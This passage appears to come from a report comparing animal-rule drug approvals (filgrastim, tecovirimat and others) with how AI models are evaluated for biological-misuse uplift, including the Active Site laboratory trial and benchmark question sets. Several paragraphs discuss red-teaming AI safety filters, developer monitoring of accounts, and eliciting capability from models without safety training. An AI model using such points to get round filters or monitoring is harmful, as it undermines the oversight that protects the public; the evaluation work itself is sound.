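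How care changes the drug's benefit is harder to predict. Good care might leave fewer deaths for the drug to prevent, as antibiotics did in the anthrax studies. But filgrastim acts almost entirely on neutrophils, so an animal it saves from infection may still bleed to death without a transfusion. In that case, poor care would reduce the drug's benefit. *Repurposing Pharmaceuticals Previously Approved by Regulatory Agencies to Medically Counter Injuries*, a 2021 review, takes the second view and lists filgrastim as requiring full supportive care.

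Neumedicines found that 31 percent of monkeys survived after 18 days of filgrastim, compared with 36 percent on placebo, according to BioCentury's *Neumedicines preclinical data*. The company ran the 2014 trial without supportive care, and if it did the same here, that could explain why filgrastim did not improve survival. Neumedicines was developing a competing drug, so it also had a commercial reason to publicize the result.

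To test this directly, investigators would randomly assign monkeys to the drug or placebo and, separately, to full or minimal care, then subtract the drug's estimated benefit under minimal care from its estimated benefit under full care. Each estimate would use only half the animals, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference between the two benefits therefore takes about four times as many monkeys as detecting an overall benefit of the same size, or nearly 200 for a study like filgrastim's.

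The sargramostim investigators tested the drug in conditions closer to a disaster, without transfusions or antibiotics chosen for each animal. Their result is therefore more useful for planning for overwhelmed hospitals. It doesn't prove that sargramostim is better than filgrastim, since the two were not compared in the same experiment.

### Treatment that starts late

Treatment in the filgrastim study began the day after irradiation. Ma and colleagues cite another macaque study in which filgrastim started at 48 hours and did not significantly improve survival. That result doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, but it gives planners little reason to count on the drug after the first day. Sargramostim did improve survival when started at 48 hours, and Ma and colleagues report some benefit when treatment began as late as 96 hours.

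Many victims would miss a 24-hour deadline because rescuers have to find them, estimate their radiation dose and get the drug to them. CDC's *Neupogen® (Filgrastim)*, a guide from the US public health agency, recommends starting filgrastim as soon as possible after a suspected or confirmed radiation dose above 2 Gy. This advice is sensible, but it covers people who would have survived untreated and people treated too late for the monkey result to apply.

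When supplies are limited, *Myeloid Cytokines for Treatment of Acute Exposure*, a US government guide, suggests starting adults on 5 micrograms per kilogram instead of 10 and giving the drug less often than daily. By the exposure comparison above, half the dose would give people about the same exposure as the monkeys had, with no margin, and skipping days as well could take them below it.

The monkeys had only been irradiated, but victims may also have burns, wounds or other injuries, which Ma and colleagues describe as common in some past accidents. The most direct human evidence comes from accident victims who took these drugs. However, they had no randomized comparison group, and doctors gave them other treatments at the same time, so if one recovers, nobody can tell how much the drug contributed.

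The survival figures therefore apply to a drug given at a particular time, after a particular dose of radiation, and alongside particular care. Yet the FDA approved both filgrastim and sargramostim, in almost identical words, to increase survival in people exposed to marrow-damaging doses of radiation. Neither approved wording includes transfusions or a deadline for treatment, so a buyer choosing between the drugs for a mass-casualty plan has to read the studies.

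The same applies to an AI safeguard. A red team may find a filter hard to beat partly because the developer's staff review suspicious accounts and ban them within hours. If another company offers the model with the same filter but without such staff, attackers can keep trying, and the red team's result no longer shows how long the filter will withstand them. A developer should report the monitoring and response times along with the test result, and repeat the test when either changes.

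### What the FDA now asks for

*Acute Radiation Syndrome* (2023), a nonbinding draft guidance from FDA, recommends that a company decide in which setting people will use its drug and give the test animals similar care. If the company expects a mass-casualty event without supportive care, it may run the main study with only the veterinary care needed to limit pain and suffering. If it expects hospitals to be working, it should propose and justify a care regimen like theirs.

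The company should measure survival once deaths have leveled off, typically at 60 days in monkeys and 30 in rodents. A drug that only postpones death does not meet this standard. For a drug against gut damage, an improvement at 10 or 15 days is useful early evidence, but the animals may still die of marrow failure later, so the company must follow them longer.

The draft is less strict about the radiation dose. The FDA generally considers one dose enough for the main study, although each laboratory should establish how deaths rise with the dose in its own animals and standardize the time of day at which it irradiates them. The FDA does not require a dose modification factor, a number *k* such that treated animals exposed to any dose *D* die at the same rate as untreated animals exposed to *D*/*k*. If *k* were 1.2, treated animals at 9 Gy would die at the same rate as untreated ones at 7.5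 Gy, and planners could use *k* to estimate the benefit across a whole population of victims. Establishing that *k* is constant would take many more animals, so the FDA's choice is understandable, but it leaves the benefit at other doses uncertain.

The FDA recommends that studies after a real event follow a protocol for recording each patient's age, estimated radiation dose, drug, treatment dose and duration, and the time from exposure to first treatment. Investigators could at least compare people who started early with people who started late, though doctors may first reach the sickest patients or those nearest a hospital.

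## Checking an approval against later human evidence

No event has yet made it possible to check how well most of the 18 products approved under the Animal Rule work in people. The best-documented exception is tecovirimat (TPOXX), which the FDA approved for smallpox in 2018. Smallpox has not returned, but in 2022 monkeypox virus, which investigators had given to monkeys in studies of the drug, began to spread among people around the world.

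### The animal evidence for tecovirimat

The drug tecovirimat blocks VP37, a protein that the smallpox virus and its relatives need to spread from cell to cell. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, lists the six main animal studies in its *Assessment report* (2026). Four were in monkeys infected with mpox virus and two were in rabbits infected with rabbitpox. Investigators injected the monkeys with a lethal dose of virus and started treatment on different days. EMA's summary of the same review, *Tecovirimat SIGA*, reports survival of 83 percent when treatment began four days after infection, 50 percent when it began at six days, and zero without treatment.

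This looked like strong evidence because the drug acts on the virus rather than the patient, it worked in two species, and the endpoint was survival. Applying the evidence to smallpox in people still required two inferences, from monkeys to people and from mpox to smallpox. A human mpox trial could check only the first.

### The trials in people with mpox

*Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Ali, Alonga and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of these trials, PALM007. Clade I is the more severe of the two main types of mpox virus, and the one the monkeys had received. Between October 2022 and July 2024, investigators randomly assigned 295 patients to tecovirimat and 302 to a placebo. The patients stayed in the hospital for the 14 days of treatment, and all received supportive care. Their median age was 11, and 65 percent had more than 100 skin lesions.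 The endpoint was the number of days until every lesion had scabbed over, peeled or healed.

The median time to healing was 7 days on tecovirimat and 8 on placebo. Patients on the drug healed at 1.13 times the rate of those on placebo (95 percent confidence interval 0.97 to 1.31, p = 0.14). At one of the two study sites, they healed at 1.59 times the placebo rate, but the groups there differed in how sick they were at the start. After adjusting for that, investigators found no difference in the drug's effect between the sites.

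The second large trial, STOMP, tested tecovirimat against clade II mpox, the milder type behind the 2022 outbreak. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators in seven countries randomly assigned 275 adults to the drug and 137 to placebo. The main analysis covered the 336 who had laboratory-confirmed mpox and active lesions. By day 29, an estimated 83 percent of the tecovirimat group had recovered, compared with 84 percent on placebo. Among participants who began with severe pain, the drug made a difference of 0.1 points on a ten-point pain scale.

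According to *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective as Treatment for Clade II Mpox* (2025), by NIAID, the US institute that funded the trial, enrollment stopped in late 2024 after an interim analysis showed that the drug was not working. The only hopeful result came at day eight, when 48 percent of the tecovirimat group had no detectable virus in their lesions, compared with 37 percent on placebo. That difference was not statistically significant, and it had almost disappeared by day 15.

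EMA reviewed two other placebo-controlled trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the two groups healed at the same rate.

| Trial | Virus | People randomized | Median days ill at entry | Tecovirimat | Placebo | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | Clade I | 597 | 6 | 7 days to heal | 8 days | 1.13 (0.97–1.31) |
| STOMP | Clade II | 412 | 8 | 83% recovered by day 29 | 84% | 0.98 (0.74–1.31) |
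| UNITY | Clade II | 480 | 9 | 17.5 days to heal | 17.6 days | 1.02 (0.92–1.12) |
| PLATINUM-UK | Clade II | 35 | 7 | 6 days to heal | 6 days | 0.93 (0.42–2.02) |

The healing times in UNITY are longer because its investigators waited for new skin to cover every lesion before counting a patient as healed. In that trial, 10 patients on tecovirimat developed new complications, compared with 18 on placebo. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

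### Did the monkeys mislead?

The simplest explanation is that the monkey studies overestimated the drug's effect in people. PALM007 closely matched those studies, since its patients were infected with the same clade of the virus. The dose does not seem to be the cause, because drug levels in the patients' blood were similar to those in healthy volunteers. EMA also ruled out drug resistance as a plausible cause.

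Biology gives another reason to doubt the animal model. Investigators injected the virus into the monkeys' veins, but people catch mpox mainly by contact. EMA's expert advisers pointed out that in people the virus, or at least the type that spread in 2022, multiplies mostly at mucosal surfaces. They also noted that the amount of virus in the blood tracks the number of lesions in animals, but does not clearly do so in people. A drug that stops a virus from spreading through the body may well look more effective in animals infected through the blood than in people infected by contact.

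The other explanation is that the human trials measured a different outcome. The monkey studies measured survival, but too few people died in any of the human trials to show whether tecovirimat saves lives. Overall mortality in PALM007 was 1.7 percent, or about 10 deaths. By the sample-size formula used for the anthrax antitoxins, a trial would need about 2,300 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 2 percent to 1 percent.

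That argument is stronger for STOMP, whose participants had a median of nine lesions, than for PALM007. Most of PALM007's Congolese patients were severely ill by the usual lesion count, and one might expect a drug that can save dying monkeys to shorten the patients' illness by more than a day.

The better defense of the approval is that the patients were treated late. They had been ill for a median of six to nine days when they entered the trials, and the original monkey studies had already shown that the drug works less well when started late. SIGA, the manufacturer, reanalyzed the PALM007 data and found the pattern it expected. The healing ratio was 1.30 in patients treated within four days of their first symptoms, 1.12 at five to seven days and 1.03 after that.

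However, this pattern is weak evidence. The interval for the earliest group runs from 0.97 to 1.73, and a rough test of the difference between the earliest and latest groups gives a p-value of about 0.3. SIGA chose these subgroups after seeing the main result. Patients had to remember when they fell ill, and nobody had defined which symptom counted as the first. In STOMP, where a quarter of the patients started treatment within five days, the results for early treatment slightly favored the placebo.

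SIGA also ran a new monkey study with clade II virus at a dose that rarely kills. Treatment from day 2 suppressed lesions strongly, treatment from day 5 suppressed them less, and treatment from day 9 or day 13 had no effect. This supports the timing explanation in monkeys, but the human trials had raised the question of whether results in monkeys would hold in people, and investigators cannot answer that with another monkey study. The rat experiment with pyridostigmine was more persuasive because investigators could combine it with a measurement in human blood.

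A trial of early treatment would help, but EMA's advisers thought it was not feasible while cases were falling. They preferred giving the drug to people who had been exposed but were not yet ill. They advised against deliberately infecting volunteers because that would be ethical only with an effective backup treatment, and there isn't one.

### What the result means for smallpox

The failure of the mpox trials should lower confidence in the smallpox approval more if a drug that works against smallpox would probably have succeeded in those trials too. Suppose a reviewer was 80 percent sure that tecovirimat saves people with smallpox, and gave a drug that doesn't a 5 percent chance of succeeding in the mpox trials. If the reviewer gave a drug that does a 90 percent chance, the failure should cut the reviewer's confidence to about 30 percent. If the reviewer gave it only a 20 percent chance,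 because the mpox patients started treatment late and had a different disease, confidence should fall only to about 77 percent.

People who now say we can learn little about smallpox from the mpox trials are in effect choosing a low figure for that chance. Before the results came in, many experts would probably have chosen a high one. In CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*, Joseph Eron, who chairs the research network that ran STOMP, recalls that scientists widely expected the drug to work against mpox. But the first monkey studies had already shown that timing matters, so that explanation was not invented after the results. A figure around 50 percent seems reasonable, and would leave the reviewer about 68 percent sure. The approval is weaker than it was, but "reasonably likely" may still be a fair description.

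The same problem will come up with AI safeguards. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to learn from, but lesser misuse, such as fraud or ordinary malware, happens often enough for a developer to see whether its filters stop it. If the filters fail, the developer can say that those attackers were different, just as SIGA can say that mpox is different from smallpox. That may be true, but the argument would be more convincing if the developer had written down beforehand how much such a failure would count against the safeguards.

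### What the regulators did

The trials tested a use that the European authorization covered, the treatment of mpox. The European Commission asked for a review in July 2025. SIGA proposed keeping the mpox use with an instruction to start treatment within five days of the first symptoms. EMA's committee agreed that late treatment might explain the failures, but it found no convincing evidence that early treatment works and noted that starting that early had mostly been infeasible even in the trials. In March 2026 the committee recommended withdrawing the mpox use, and the Commission withdrew it on May 29.

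The committee kept the drug's approval for smallpox, cowpox and complications of smallpox vaccination. EMA's *Scientific conclusions* gives three reasons: these diseases run a different course from mpox, no human trial has produced evidence against the drug in any of them, and doctors would try to treat smallpox early. The product information must now state that no human efficacy data exist for these uses.

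It is slightly odd that Europe has withdrawn the mpox use, for which the animal evidence was most direct because the monkeys had mpox virus. The smallpox use requires an extra inference from one virus to another, but it remains approved because nobody can test it. This outcome would be hard to defend on the evidence alone. It makes more sense as a decision about what to keep in a stockpile, since smallpox is far deadlier, there are few alternatives, and the trials found no new safety problem. The committee's assumption of early treatment seems optimistic for the first victims of a surprise attack, whose infection doctors might recognize only from the rash.

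The FDA had never approved tecovirimat for mpox, so it had no mpox approval to withdraw, and its smallpox approval still stands. The FDA's *Mpox* explains that the Animal Rule is no longer a viable route to approving an mpox treatment, because human trials have proved feasible and ethical. CDC's *Tecovirimat (TPOXX) for Treatment of Monkeypox* limits access for mpox to people with severe disease or a high risk of it, including children, pregnant patients and people with severely weakened immune systems. STOMP gave all such patients the drug instead of randomizing them, so its main result doesn't apply to the people who most need a treatment. According to SIGA, the drug is still approved for mpox in Britain and Japan.

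### Approvals that human evidence has supported

The best supporting case is the approval of ciprofloxacin for plague. Plague still breaks out regularly in Madagascar, and a randomized trial there called IMASOY compared ciprofloxacin alone with a few days of an injected antibiotic followed by ciprofloxacin. Treatment failed at about the same rate in both groups, in fewer than one patient in ten. Untreated plague kills a large share of its victims, so this is good evidence that the drug works, even without a placebo group. The trial only partly checks the approval, because its patients had bubonic plague, which usually begins with a flea bite, while the monkeys in the studies behind the approval had inhaled the bacterium.

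Doctors have also given the botulism antitoxin BAT to people who caught the disease naturally, usually from food. CDC researchers found that patients who received it within two days of their first symptoms spent less time in the hospital than those treated later. This is expected, because the antitoxin can neutralize toxin in the blood but cannot reverse paralysis that has already set in. But the patients were not randomly assigned to early or late treatment, and those diagnosed quickly may get better care in other ways too.

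Most of the other products have either no human evidence, as with pyridostigmine against a lethal dose of soman, or only evidence that is indirect or comes from patients without a comparison group, as with the radiation drugs. This record cannot give a reliable success rate. If plague counts as one success and mpox as one failure, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of approvals that human trials would confirm runs from about 1 to 99 percent. The two are also not a random sample, since investigators could run these trials only because the diseases still occur naturally.

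### Criticisms of the rule, and the replies

Many treatments that work in animals fail in people, as the FDA acknowledged when it wrote the rule. The rule's defenders can reply that its four criteria require much more than an ordinary animal study does, and that results should carry over to people better for drugs that attack a microbe than for drugs that act on the patient's own body. Tecovirimat weakens this reply because it attacks a microbe and met the criteria, yet had no measurable benefit for most people with mpox.

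A better reply is that the alternative is often no approved treatment. If a safe drug in the stockpile turns out not to work, the government has wasted money and perhaps neglected something better, but the drug itself has not harmed anyone. In STOMP, serious or severe side effects were about as common with the drug as with placebo. The reply is less convincing for a product that healthy people would take as a precaution, or one with dangerous side effects.

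Another criticism is that the duty to verify is rarely triggered because attacks are rare. SIGA must run a controlled trial if smallpox breaks out, and EMA reports no activity under that obligation. The mpox trials show that related diseases can provide a partial check, but public funders sponsored PALM007 and STOMP, and SIGA's role in STOMP was to supply the drug. Europe's annual reviews then ensured that someone acted on the results, but the Commission's decision came 21 months after the PALM007 results were announced in August 2024.

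Outbreaks can also end before investigators are ready to study them. The PLATINUM-UK trial was planned for 500 patients but recruited 35. Two related trials, in Canada and the EU, recruited 37 and 13. Investigators who want to learn from a short emergency need a protocol, funding and ethical approval in place before it starts.

Critics also worry, with some reason, that approval creates false confidence. The six randomized trials of tecovirimat enrolled about 1,570 people. During the same outbreak, doctors prescribed the drug to about 7,100 Americans through a CDC access program that had no comparison group. More than 76 percent of those patients recovered without lasting effects, but most people with mpox recover anyway, so this is almost no evidence of whether the drug worked. If a third of the patients in the program had joined a randomized trial instead, the number of people in randomized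 trials would have more than doubled.

Using the drug so widely may also have contributed to resistance. A single small change in VP37 can make a virus much less susceptible to tecovirimat. Resistance has appeared in fewer than 1 percent of samples, mostly from patients with severely weakened immune systems who took the drug for a long time. But EMA warned that unnecessary prescribing could spread resistance.

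Doctors used tecovirimat partly because they had little else to offer, not only because it was approved. The FDA had also kept the drug's status clear by treating its use for mpox as investigational. The label's notice about animal evidence addresses the same worry, but it does not convey how uncertain the inference is, and Eron's remark suggests that experts underestimated that uncertainty too.

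Other critics say the FDA's Animal Rule is too slow and demanding. In the rule's first nine years, the FDA approved two products under it, pyridostigmine and Cyanokit, and GAO points out that both had been developed before the rule existed. France had approved Cyanokit's active ingredient in 1996. The FDA approved 14 more products under the rule in the following decade.

Officials and developers described the early problems to GAO as growing pains. Few animal models existed, developers had almost no earlier approvals to copy, and the FDA's expectations were unclear. Companies also received conflicting advice from the FDA and from BARDA, the federal agency that funds much of this work. In 2010 BARDA began requiring its contractors to share everything the FDA told them. Each approval showed later applicants what kind of evidence would be enough, and the FDA's 2015 guidance put more of its expectations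 in writing.

If this account is right, much of the delay came from uncertainty about the standard rather than the standard itself, and the FDA could reduce the delay without accepting weaker evidence. But GAO's evidence is one-sided, because the six developers it heard from had all won an approval since 2012. Companies that gave up might have described the delay differently. The tecovirimat trials give no reason to think that the FDA asks for too much before approval. They suggest that it would gain more from planning the human studies while the animal studies are still under way.

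## Measuring how much an AI model helps a would-be attacker

To judge an AI model's safeguards, evaluators first need to know how dangerous the model would be without them. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers use three indirect tests: question sets for the model to answer, computer tasks that people do with or without AI, and laboratory work on harmless materials. Two studies from February 2026 tested models from mid-2025. In one, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer tasks, while in the other, slightly fewer novices finished the laboratory work with AI than without it.

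### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about solving problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. The biosecurity organization SecureBio developed it with industry support, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Good questions take experts a long time to write. For part of *LABBench2* (2026), specialists took real laboratory protocols, some unpublished, and planted an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The model has to work out what went wrong.

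Once the questions are written, testing a new model on them takes little effort. Developers used low scores to help rule out danger, but they no longer can because models have overtaken the experts. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60 percent on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry.

A high score on a knowledge test shows that a model has knowledge an attacker might want, but not that the attacker could use it. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a plan for a group of evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, points out that a higher score may be little evidence of increased risk if attackers still lack materials, practical skill or a laboratory.

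Newer question sets are closer to real work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks for complete plans for assembling DNA, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent. It failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 protocol-writing tasks. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but it skipped checks that an experienced biologist would routinely make. Repeated attempts help a novice only if the novice can tell which plan is right.

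Other new tests address different weaknesses. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because the tidy images in scientific papers may hide how ambiguous everyday results are. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts the outcomes of seven academics' unpublished experiments. The model cannot have read the answers, but the test has only 21 results.

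Computer tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three real experiments succeeded, a higher rate than in simulation. This is probably because investigators showed the model the error messages during the real experiments and let it fix the errors, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. However, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 percent.

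### People working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people from non-technical fields answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, each did one longer task, usually under one randomly assigned condition. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

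AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure with and without AI.

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less time than the novices had.

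The AI often did better alone than novices did with its help. On one molecular biology test, it scored 49 percent, while novices using it scored 25 percent. The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45 percent of the time. Such mistakes could delay laboratory work by weeks, even if they lose only a few points on a test.

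AI did not help on one long virology task, where novices scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without it. The investigators had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed much of the AI's advantage. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding them the right source. However, the result is hard to interpret because the investigators also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

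Only ten people answered the written questions, so the results depend a lot on who they were. The study also could not show whether anyone could carry out the work. The UK institute went further by testing protocols in a laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but a comparison group is needed to know how much of that success is due to the AI.

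### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Investigators randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

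The investigators gave participants goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included materials they did not need. Three of the five tasks were core tasks, namely growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators registered completion of all three as the main endpoint before the trial began. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had access to AI.

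Four people in the AI group reached that endpoint (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The results for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
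| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, but the 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

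The main result also depended on whether the same people happened to succeed at both tasks. In the AI group, about 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet group, about nine produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. The AI group would have come out ahead if two more of its members had done both.

### How much uplift the trial can rule out

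The uncertainty in the difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, from groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂, is roughly

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

For 4 out of 77 and 5 out of 76, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 percentage points. The difference is −1.4 points, and 1.96 × 3.8 is about 7.5, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −9 to +6. This approximation is crude with so few successes, but it is good enough to show how uncertain the result is. AI might have lowered the completion rate, or it might have raised it from 6.6 percent to nearly 13 percent. "No significant difference" therefore does not show that the models were safe.

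The investigators had planned for 75 people per group, which would have been enough if about 19 percent completed the task without AI and 40 percent with it. At the completion rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 80 percent power would take about 320 people per group, by the formula used for the anthrax antitoxins. A difference was hard to detect in this trial because hardly anyone succeeded with or without AI, while in the antitoxin studies it was hard to detect because antibiotics alone saved nearly every animal.

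Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, though they chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

A developer that wants to use such a trial as evidence of safety should decide beforehand how much uplift it could accept, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. The trial comparing the anthrax vaccine Cyfendus with BioThrax worked this way, with a preset margin of 15 points. The Active Site trial set no such limit because its purpose was to detect uplift. Its result would meet a limit of ten points but not one of five.

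### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Both studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference in AI ability is unlikely to explain why their results differ. The disagreement is more like the one between the rat and monkey results in the pyridostigmine studies, where the useful question was which animal responds as people do. The useful question here is which test better predicts what an attacker could do.

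Practical skill may be the real obstacle. People often learn laboratory technique by watching, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But the cell-growing task is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Experts expected novices to struggle with it because it depends on technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seemed to help more there than on any other task. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined experience, which is some evidence but not a measurement.

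Bad advice from the AI was probably part of the problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, a step they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

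The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41 percent. Still, the reanalysis suggests that poor laboratory technique alone doesn't explain the result. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly worded questions better.

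Participants may also have used the AI badly. Everyone had four hours of training in its use, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph of their cells might have helped the model spot a problem. People who used the AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, since people who are struggling may ask more questions.

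A further trial could separate these explanations. Investigators could give one group AI as before, and give another group AI plus verified answers to the steps done on a computer. If the second group finished far more often, bad advice was the main obstacle; otherwise, practical skill would look more important.

### What forecasters expected

The laboratory result surprised most people who had studied the question. Before it came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were a completion rate of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists expected 30 and 40 percent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8 and 16 percent.

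There were only 17 virologists, and they expected AI to add just 10 points. Their forecast for the AI group was about 35 points too high, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI by about 23 points. The completion rate in the internet group is therefore one of the trial's most useful results, because it gives later studies a baseline.

When 65 of the forecasters saw the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That change seems about right for a surprising but imprecise result. Because the forecasters had put their forecasts on record, nobody could later claim to have expected the outcome, as people could after the tecovirimat trials.

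The forecasters also predicted that if someone repeated the trial, 7 percent of the AI group would finish in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Those figures may be too low if wrong advice from AI models held people back in 2025 and newer models no longer give it.

### Trials that take longer than a product cycle

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in an essay for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million. He puts the cost of the VCT at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, the predecessor of *LABBench2*, at $2.9 million, so a large developer could afford a laboratory trial. Time is the bigger problem. A team of four worked on the trial for over a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the trial. Participants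 received GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This is a good use of a slow test, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. He notes, though, that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. That is a problem for a company that has published a model's weights, because it cannot take them back.

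The Frontier Model Forum also announced a large laboratory study of novices, funded with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Its design and funders match those of the Active Site trial, so it appears to be the same study and not independent confirmation. The Forum represents AI developers, who benefit from a finding of little uplift. Both funders had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but neither had authority over the design. The registered endpoint and blinded judging also left little room to influence the result.

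The evidence on newer models is less direct. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These are a developer's conclusions about its own model, but the Active Site result is a poor reason to dismiss them because it comes from models more than a year older.

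### Novices and experts

Some people think trials with novices measure the wrong thing. An expert knows what to ask, notices a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps. Experts should therefore benefit from a new model first, perhaps months before novices succeed with it. Not all past attackers were novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees in science.

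Novices may still pose the greater danger because there are far more of them. Suppose one American in a million would carry out a mass killing if able to. That is 300 potential attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. Experts would then pose the greater danger only if each was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed or would do correspondingly more harm, which is possible for a weapon that is difficult to make or use. The comparison also leaves out biology graduates and technicians, who outnumber the experts and are more capable than the novices.

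The argument for testing experts seems strong, particularly for early warning, but it is not a reason to stop testing novices. Righetti expects expert trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at designing something new is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Experts also differ greatly in experience, so a small randomized trial could easily end up with unequal groups. Investigators could instead compare each expert's performance on one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half using AI first. The tasks would need to be equally hard, and what experts learned on the first must not help them on the second.

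### What a failed test proves

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish lower bounds on a model's capability but never upper bounds, because a model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded with a better method. In one computer security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

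The argument is strictly correct, but no finite set of observations can prove that anything is impossible, and regulators still have to make decisions. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept a weaker standard for misuse by people. Evaluators have to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do. If evaluators are better at this than the attackers and still can't get the model to help with an attack, that result is reassuring.

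Evaluators might be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model if they can use a version without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government with its own specialists. The two also thought the tests of 2024 fell well short of their standard.

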